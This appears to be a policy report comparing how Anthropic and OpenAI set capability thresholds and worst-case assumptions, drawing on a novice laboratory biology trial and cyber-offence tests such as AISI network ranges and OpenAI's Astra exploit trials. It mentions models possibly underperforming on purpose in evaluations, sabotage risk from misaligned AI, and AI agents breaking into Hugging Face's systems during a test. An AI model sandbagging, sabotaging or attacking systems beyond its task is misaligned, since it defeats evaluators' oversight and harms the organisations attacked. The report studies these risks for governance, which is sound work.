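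OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and mostly called for society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed out that the first version had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. In his view, the developer still needs its own response even if society must respond too.

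A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers a related harm, "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference. OpenAI wrote the framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets no capability tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks may be better handled by monitoring after release than by testing before it. It does set tiers for loss of control, though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory.

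Anthropic has no formal measurability criterion, but ease of measurement still affects what it tests. Its threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the other fields and partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, automatically required stronger safeguards once a model reached a replication threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication at the original level did not call for ASL-3 protections. The 2026 table has no separate row for replication, though the row on misaligned AI covers some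 of the same concerns.

The table has no cyber threshold either, so an Anthropic model could become far better at breaking into computer systems without crossing a threshold written for that risk. Anthropic says that it limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and deals with other risks elsewhere. Its risk reports must cover the threats in the table "at a minimum", so they can include cyber-attacks. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a cyber result can halt development. Two leading developers therefore disagree about whether cyber-offence belongs on the list, which matters to anyone who uses these documents to find out which worst cases are credible.

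### The "cannot rule out" rule

Many tests are better at showing that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses probably can't coach a novice through making one, but a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the developer can then neither rule the capability out nor prove that the model is dangerous.

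OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. An inconclusive test then has the same effect as a positive one. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) explains that OpenAI first applied its Critical cyber safeguards to its Astra model on this basis.

Anthropic adopted a similar rule in October 2024. It replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Without that case, passing the old tests would no longer be enough.

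This shifts the burden of proof in the direction ILGRA recommends, and it is the most precautionary part of either framework. But OpenAI describes the practice as an example of what it has done "out of an abundance of caution", not as a promise about every future model. The *Preparedness Framework* also lets the company's internal Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if its automated test scores stay below preset levels. The group can ask for deeper research but does not have to.

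Another difficulty is deciding how much doubt should trigger the rule. No finite set of tests can exclude a capability with certainty, so the rule, read literally, would apply to every model. In practice, someone has to decide when the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore, and neither company gives a figure. At OpenAI, the advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides.

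The rule also makes thresholds less informative as models improve. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025). Once a company assumes this about every new model, the High threshold no longer helps it distinguish between them.

False alarms also waste resources. When OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, such as a web browser or code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. That overhead is modest if it prevents a catastrophe, but it gives a company a reason to conclude that it can rule a capability out.

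### Safety margins and early warnings

A developer can avoid some of these hard judgements by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose experts believe that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 80% of a set of tasks. The company might start adding safeguards at 50%. The gap of 30 points is a safety margin, and the lower score is an early warning. (These figures are invented.)

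The margin gives the company time to prepare and allows for abilities that the testers failed to bring out. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. It tries to narrow the gap between measured and actual ability by testing versions of the model that rarely refuse, with the best supporting software available. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI will either find a way around this or use a conservative upper estimate of its ability.

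OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Reaching one can lead to a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies. The framework does not give the scores, so outsiders can't tell from it how much margin they leave. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber-attacks but not the critical level.

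Anthropic once had a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute set by its 2023 policy. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The company also planned to test models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of the dangerous level.

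The method depended on predicting what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and nobody could predict this reliably. A year later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its record of policy changes that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some other tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers. It judged the resulting risk to be small. Anthropic then replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how far further progress would take a model, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

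The correction was honest, but it left the company with less protection against its own optimism. Outsiders can check whether a developer has kept to a numerical margin, even a badly chosen one, much more easily than they can check an informal estimate. The people making that estimate also work for a company that wants to release the model.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied capability thresholds to safety levels, which set the safeguards a model needed. The company committed not to train or release a model without the required safeguards, whatever its competitors did. To apply this policy, the company had to determine clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which was becoming hard to do.

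Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the difficulty. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that it judged Opus 4.6 not to have crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

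Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it still did much of the work that a crossing would have required. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the test results and the safeguards, estimate the risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify it. The new policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make, rather than listing controls for future capability levels as the old one did. If a model could help novices make known weapons, the developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become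 significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using it.

Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. First, nobody can yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a future threshold, or which controls will then be enough, so a fixed list would be too rigid. Second, there is a collective action problem: if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

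The first argument is strong. The Opus 4.6 judgement shows that a yes-or-no threshold can force a company to claim more certainty than it has, whereas in a report it can describe its doubt and what it is doing about it. The new row on misaligned AI also applies as soon as serious sabotage is "plausible", so Anthropic has to address that danger without first proving that a model can replace a junior researcher. This is close to HSE's approach of planning around a credible scenario.

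The second argument concerns what a company should do when its rivals take risks, so it would apply even if Anthropic could measure every capability perfectly. It is also the argument that weakens the commitment. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. If a competitor is close behind, the policy leaves whether to delay to the company's judgement.

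Critics worried about the loss of a clear stopping point. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* magazine that danger could then build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new checks do not fully address this concern. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

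The research threshold is now much higher. A model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress must run at double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold.

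In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not meet the second condition if it greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. This is consistent with the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it means that AI could do much of the work of AI research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

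### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI has kept its fixed thresholds, but events in the summer of 2026 showed a gap in what they covered. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *Preparedness Framework* mostly sets out what must happen before OpenAI releases a model or uses it widely inside the company, but this harm happened during testing.

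On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach than the framework provided and would "evolve" the document to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training as well as release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this a rewrite, but the announcement contained no new thresholds or definition of severe harm. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still used the 2025 wording to judge that Astra had reached the Critical level.

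An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the 2025 text did not specify what OpenAI would do at the Critical level beyond halting development until it had worked out suitable safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI described the safeguards for a Critical cyber model in a blog post on 1 September and released Astra two days later. A worst-case assumption is much less useful if the company works out its response only after the model exists, when delay is most expensive.

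The revision has since moved towards safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It was still working on a framework to formalise this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the company's safeguards by stage, from research in sealed-off environments to internal use and public release.

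### How companies justify their thresholds

Independent reviewers have found the reasoning behind the thresholds inadequate. In 2025, SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. This fits Koessler and colleagues' criticism that companies gave too little thought to likelihood.

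Two OpenAI documents suggest that the company did not derive its capability thresholds from its severity figures. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a far lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Working backwards from that lower bar should have produced lower capability thresholds, but the document's middle tier for biological weapons has almost the same wording as the *Preparedness Framework*'s High threshold, and its top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold.

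The severity figure therefore seems to help OpenAI choose which kinds of harm to consider, while expert judgement about attackers and their obstacles sets the threshold for a model's ability. That is defensible, given how little anyone knows about the numbers. But a government that adopted one of these thresholds for its own worst case would be relying on the company's judgement about who the attackers are and what stops them, and the frameworks contain little of the evidence for that judgement.

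## What worst case do the biological tests support?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's first biological thresholds both concern a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known weapon. Their higher thresholds concern new weapons and more capable attackers. To decide whether to plan for either scenario, an official needs to know how much an AI model helps with the steps that currently stop people. The answer depends heavily on whether testers examined written work or laboratory work.

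### The kinds of test

Knowledge questions are the easiest test to run, because a developer can put them to every new model without recruiting participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol writing and troubleshooting. But a high score doesn't show that a model could coach a novice, because experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong.

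In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge the quality of that help. They can spot errors that no answer key would cover, but the result depends on who the specialists are and how hard they try.

Planning trials are uplift studies of written work, such as the virus-protocol study that CSIS cites. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). For four of the task sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best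 performance.

A laboratory trial is the only one of these tests that shows whether people can do the work, not just describe it. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they are still proxies, since nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus.

Developers usually combine several methods. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers knowledge questions, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming and trials of whether AI helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. A year later, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with one trial on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biological scenario.

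### The laboratory trial

From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with complex laboratory biology. They assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

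The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and nobody could ask another person for help.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the middle three, which together model the essential steps in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

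| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval or P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

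A ratio above 1 favours the AI group. On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse, but the difference was well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant when the analysis included all participants.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the task of growing cells. The result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 significance threshold among all participants and met it among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. The second result deserves some caution because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the added risk of false positives, and people who keep attending may differ from those who drop out. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

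The AI group got further through the work even when they didn't finish it. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Their statistical model gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people reach a later step.

The pooled estimates in the table combine evidence from all five tasks. Hong and colleagues decided on this analysis after the trial, because so few people had completed the harder tasks. They estimate that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, and put the probability that it helped at all at 85.5%.

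How participants used the models partly explains why the benefit was so much smaller than in written tests. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more heavily or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so greater use alone may not have raised the benefit to the level seen in written tests.

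### Effects that the trial could not exclude

The interval on the main outcome is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, so the finding of "no significant difference" does not show that AI had no effect.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a ratio of 2.1. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%, a ratio of about 2.3. Both ratios fall inside the final interval, so the trial did not rule out a relative effect of either size.

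The trial was too small because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it had tripled them. By the standards they used to plan the trial, detecting a 1.4-fold improvement from a starting success rate of 6.6% would take about 1,800 people in each group.

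The trial is more informative about absolute numbers. By a standard method for comparing two percentages, the same counts are compatible with an increase of at most about 7 percentage points, far below the 22 points in the original plan. If 1,000 similar people had the same laboratory and materials, about 66 would complete the core tasks without AI, and a 7-point increase would add about 70 more. This limit is useful to an official estimating how many additional capable attackers there might be, but it applies only to these people, tasks and models.

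The five people who succeeded without AI also matter for a worst-case assumption. Following HSE's approach, an official would ask whether a novice could complete these steps at all, and the trial shows that a few can do so using the internet. It does not show that they could make a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project. Most real attempts may fail at the steps the trial left out.

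There are two reasons not to treat the trial's result as an upper limit for current models. First, it describes an average novice, whereas a worst case concerns the people who get the most from the model. In the written tests, the models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them, so a more skilful user could probably get more help. Second, the newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

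### Decisions on known weapons

Developers had to decide on safeguards without waiting for a laboratory result. In each of these four decisions, the company planned for one scenario and set aside a more severe one:

| Model | Scenario that the developer assumed | Scenario that it set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | A person with a basic science background gets substantial help with a weapon | A state weapons programme gets substantial help |
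| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | A novice gets meaningful help in creating a known threat | An expert creates a highly dangerous new threat, or the model produces one without human help |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | A person with a basic technical background makes a known weapon | A team uses the model in place of the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | As for Opus 5.5 | As for Opus 5.5 |

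Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give people with basic training the kind of help that requires them. According to a news report reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said at the launch that someone could try to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic makes the comparison with COVID-19 only for novel weapons and well-resourced teams. Because Anthropic has been inconsistent about how much harm a less skilled attacker could cause, an official who borrows these scenarios has to decide how much to assume.

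The laboratory trial is a rare check on this precaution, since it began about a month after the launch and Opus 4 was one of the models that participants could use. Its results suggest that the assumption was harsher than the average novice's experience justified. But even if the results had been available in May 2025, they would not have been enough for Anthropic to drop the assumption, because they did not rule out a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues published them nine months after the launch, so a developer that waited for them would have left the model without those safeguards, or kept it off the market, for most of a year.

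OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the model as High, but not Critical, in biology and chemistry. It chose High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

By September 2026, Anthropic was more definite. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, a level Anthropic calls CB-1. The higher level, CB-2, covers novel weapons. Three weeks later, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 in that model's *System Card* (2026), and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as the Fable models.

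This evidence makes it reasonable to plan for the CB-1 scenario. Written tests show that models can provide much of the knowledge, and the only laboratory trial described here did not rule out a worthwhile improvement in novices' performance, even with models that are now more than a year old. The evidence does not support assuming that most novices with an AI model would succeed. In the trial, about 95% of them failed to complete the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory.

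### Decisions on novel weapons

Anthropic has set the CB-2 scenario aside for each of its models so far, but with varying confidence. For Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called that decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Those two statements are compatible because CB-2 concerns replacing a specialist. If a team already has the specialist and the model lets everyone work much faster, the danger has increased but the model may still fall short of the threshold. A decision that a model has not reached CB-2 is therefore little evidence about the risk from a team that already has a specialist. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protections against both levels for the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 release,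 although it judged that the model had reached only the lower one. In effect, Anthropic was already planning for part of the scenario it had formally set aside. The essay proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces the obstacles to making a weapon.

Anthropic kept recent models below CB-2 mostly because of their poor scientific judgement. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Expert teams used Mythos 5.2 in two research exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the results.

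The models appear to have saved the teams a great deal of time. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, and that the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise, and 14 of the 16 in the Opus 5.5 exercise, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions about what would have happened, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no AI.

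The quality of the work was much less impressive, with no report scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing the literature and analysing data, but it cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. It put strong biological safeguards on Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is less restricted.

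Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but he is concerned about the next few models. He wants Anthropic to explain what score would have changed its decision, and he doubts that the method would reveal a sudden change before it happened. Somebody might find a way around the models' characteristic failures, which would make their other abilities much more dangerous.

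This objection is serious because so much depends on one weakness, the model's poor judgement. If a model can already do weeks of analysis in two days, but poor judgement makes the result unusable, a better way of checking its ideas could matter more than several rounds of ordinary improvement. Another AI model, new software or a human specialist might provide that check after the tests, and evaluators would get little warning of it from a steady rise in test scores.

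The tests are also hard to repeat often. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the CB-2 judgement depends on tests that need a lot of human work. People with the right expertise are scarce, and developers now release models every few weeks or months. Automated tests would be quicker, but the review reports no known automated CB-2 test newer than one Anthropic introduced in May 2026, in which a model designs RNA sequences.

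### Novices may be the wrong people to test

A trial with novices can miss the danger if the most likely attackers are trained scientists. Novices struggle with manual technique, which a chatbot is poorly suited to teach. A trained biologist already has that technique, can ask precise questions and can recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues give this difference in expertise as one explanation for their weak result, and note that other studies have found that AI speeds up trained researchers' work.

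Some evidence suggests that the concern is practical. In CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic reports blocking scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This wording does not establish that anyone was building a weapon, and outsiders cannot easily check a developer's account of its own users. But these scientists are very different from the undergraduates in the laboratory trial.

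The plan should still account for novices. Far more people have a little scientific training than are expert biologists, so a small improvement in each novice's chances could add many capable attackers. The model may also add less to what trained biologists can do, since they can already do more without AI. But a reassuring result for novices doesn't show the most that anyone could do with the model.

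Anthropic's CB-2 exercises involve experts, but they test whether a model can replace a top specialist in a well-funded team. Neither those exercises nor the novice trial covers a biologist with several years of laboratory experience who works alone on a known agent. Such a biologist has the hands-on skill that the novices lacked and doesn't need the original scientific judgement that Mythos 5.2 lacks. A laboratory trial with these biologists would also be easier to interpret, because more of them would succeed. If half completed the tasks without AI, about 100 people in each group would be enough to detect a 1.4-fold improvement, whereas a trial with novices would need 1,800.

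## What worst case do the cyber-offence tests support?

Testers can let an AI model attack real software on a sealed network and see whether it gets in, so cyber tests come much closer to the harm than biological tests do. Tests in 2026 showed that leading models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. The tests provide much less evidence about attacks on organisations that notice an intruder and respond, and the most severe scenarios usually involve such attacks.

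### What each kind of test leaves out

An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner does not allow. Testers use four main kinds of test:

| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set exercise | A small program with a deliberate weakness | Break in and find a hidden piece of text | Linking many steps together, and defenders |
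| Exploit-building benchmark | Real software with a known flaw, often with the repair | Turn the flaw into a working exploit | Finding the flaw, and reaching a victim |
| Simulated company network | Access to one part of the network | Take over the rest | Getting in, defenders and alarms |
| Trial on real software | Current software and a goal | Find an unknown flaw and exploit it | A live organisation that can respond |

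The set exercises are the capture-the-flag puzzles that Goemans and colleagues chose as proxy tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested new models on them since 2023. No model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

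A model that can complete separate tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, notes that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

AISI measures this with simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

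AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

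AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range. The failure was therefore weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems, and not a good reason to leave such attacks out of the plan. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model, tested by May 2026, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

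Anterola and colleagues based their $12 billion ransomware estimate on a result like this one. With 3 successes in 10 instead of 6, the estimate would have been $6 billion. Because ten attempts are so few, 6 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Even an exact rate would apply only to a network that nobody was defending. Results from the test ranges are good evidence for a worst case in which criminals automatically take over poorly protected organisations, but they can't establish a success rate against a large bank or a power grid operator with a competent security team.

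### How the worst case for Astra changed

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity, a level where the assumed worst case is existing kinds of attack on a much larger scale.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. That level covers attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and better protected its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.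 On 18 August, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

This inconclusive result made the assumed attack more severe and changed the assumed source of harm. An unreleased model has no malicious customers, so restrictions inside the company make sense only if the model might act without permission or someone might steal it.

OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Astra was not involved in that incident, and OpenAI paused in response to actual harm rather than to a capability result. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

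On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The evidence it published varies a great deal in strength.

The weakest part of the evidence is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models receive a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from memory.

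OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which tabulates OpenAI's launch scores, Astra scored 39.0% on these and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%. Astra also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about.

The best evidence comes from trials on a browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working exploit for the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the kernel trial, Astra broke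 the protections within 12 hours and went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

These trials used real, hardened software, and Astra found the flaws itself. But the Critical threshold refers to "many" such systems, and OpenAI describes only two. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds some breadth, with 226 challenges on current software and hardware and no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a modern mobile phone.

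However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its browser challenge, for example, it had switched off the sandbox, which isolates a compromised web page from the rest of the computer. OpenAI reports that Astra's exploit escaped the sandbox. The two testers may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have given the model more time and help. OpenAI's designation is reasonable, because a model that can break two such targets in under two days each can probably break others, but it involves a judgement about how far two successes generalise.

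Irregular's results also show why an official shouldn't rely much on the hardest challenges to cap the worst case:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so predicted difficulty is a poor guide to model performance. There were also only seven Elite challenges, and failing all seven is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 35%.

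OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with access to its strongest cyber functions limited. The system card describes three catastrophic scenarios that the safeguards are meant to prevent:

- Somebody develops an exploit that can spread by itself through a widely used system.
- Somebody disrupts industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.
- Somebody breaks into international financial systems, with consequences costing billions of dollars.

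The published tests only partly support these scenarios. The browser exploit worked when the browser opened a malicious file, and the kernel exploit required an account on the machine, so neither would spread by itself. An attacker trying to steal billions from a bank would probably also have to stay hidden for a long time. In Irregular's separate tests of evasion, Astra succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was much better at breaking in.

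HSE's approach would still allow an official to plan for all three scenarios, since what Astra did in the laboratory could plausibly lead to each of them. But the official would be assuming the spread, the stealth and the cost. The tests directly support the narrower assumption that an attacker with full access to such a model could obtain new exploits for major software in a few days, without being an expert in finding flaws.

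### When models get full marks

ExploitBench can no longer show whether one leading model is more dangerous than another. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that the model "saturates" the benchmark. A successor could be twice as good at building exploits and get the same score. A full score justifies raising the worst case to the level the test covers, but it doesn't set an upper limit.

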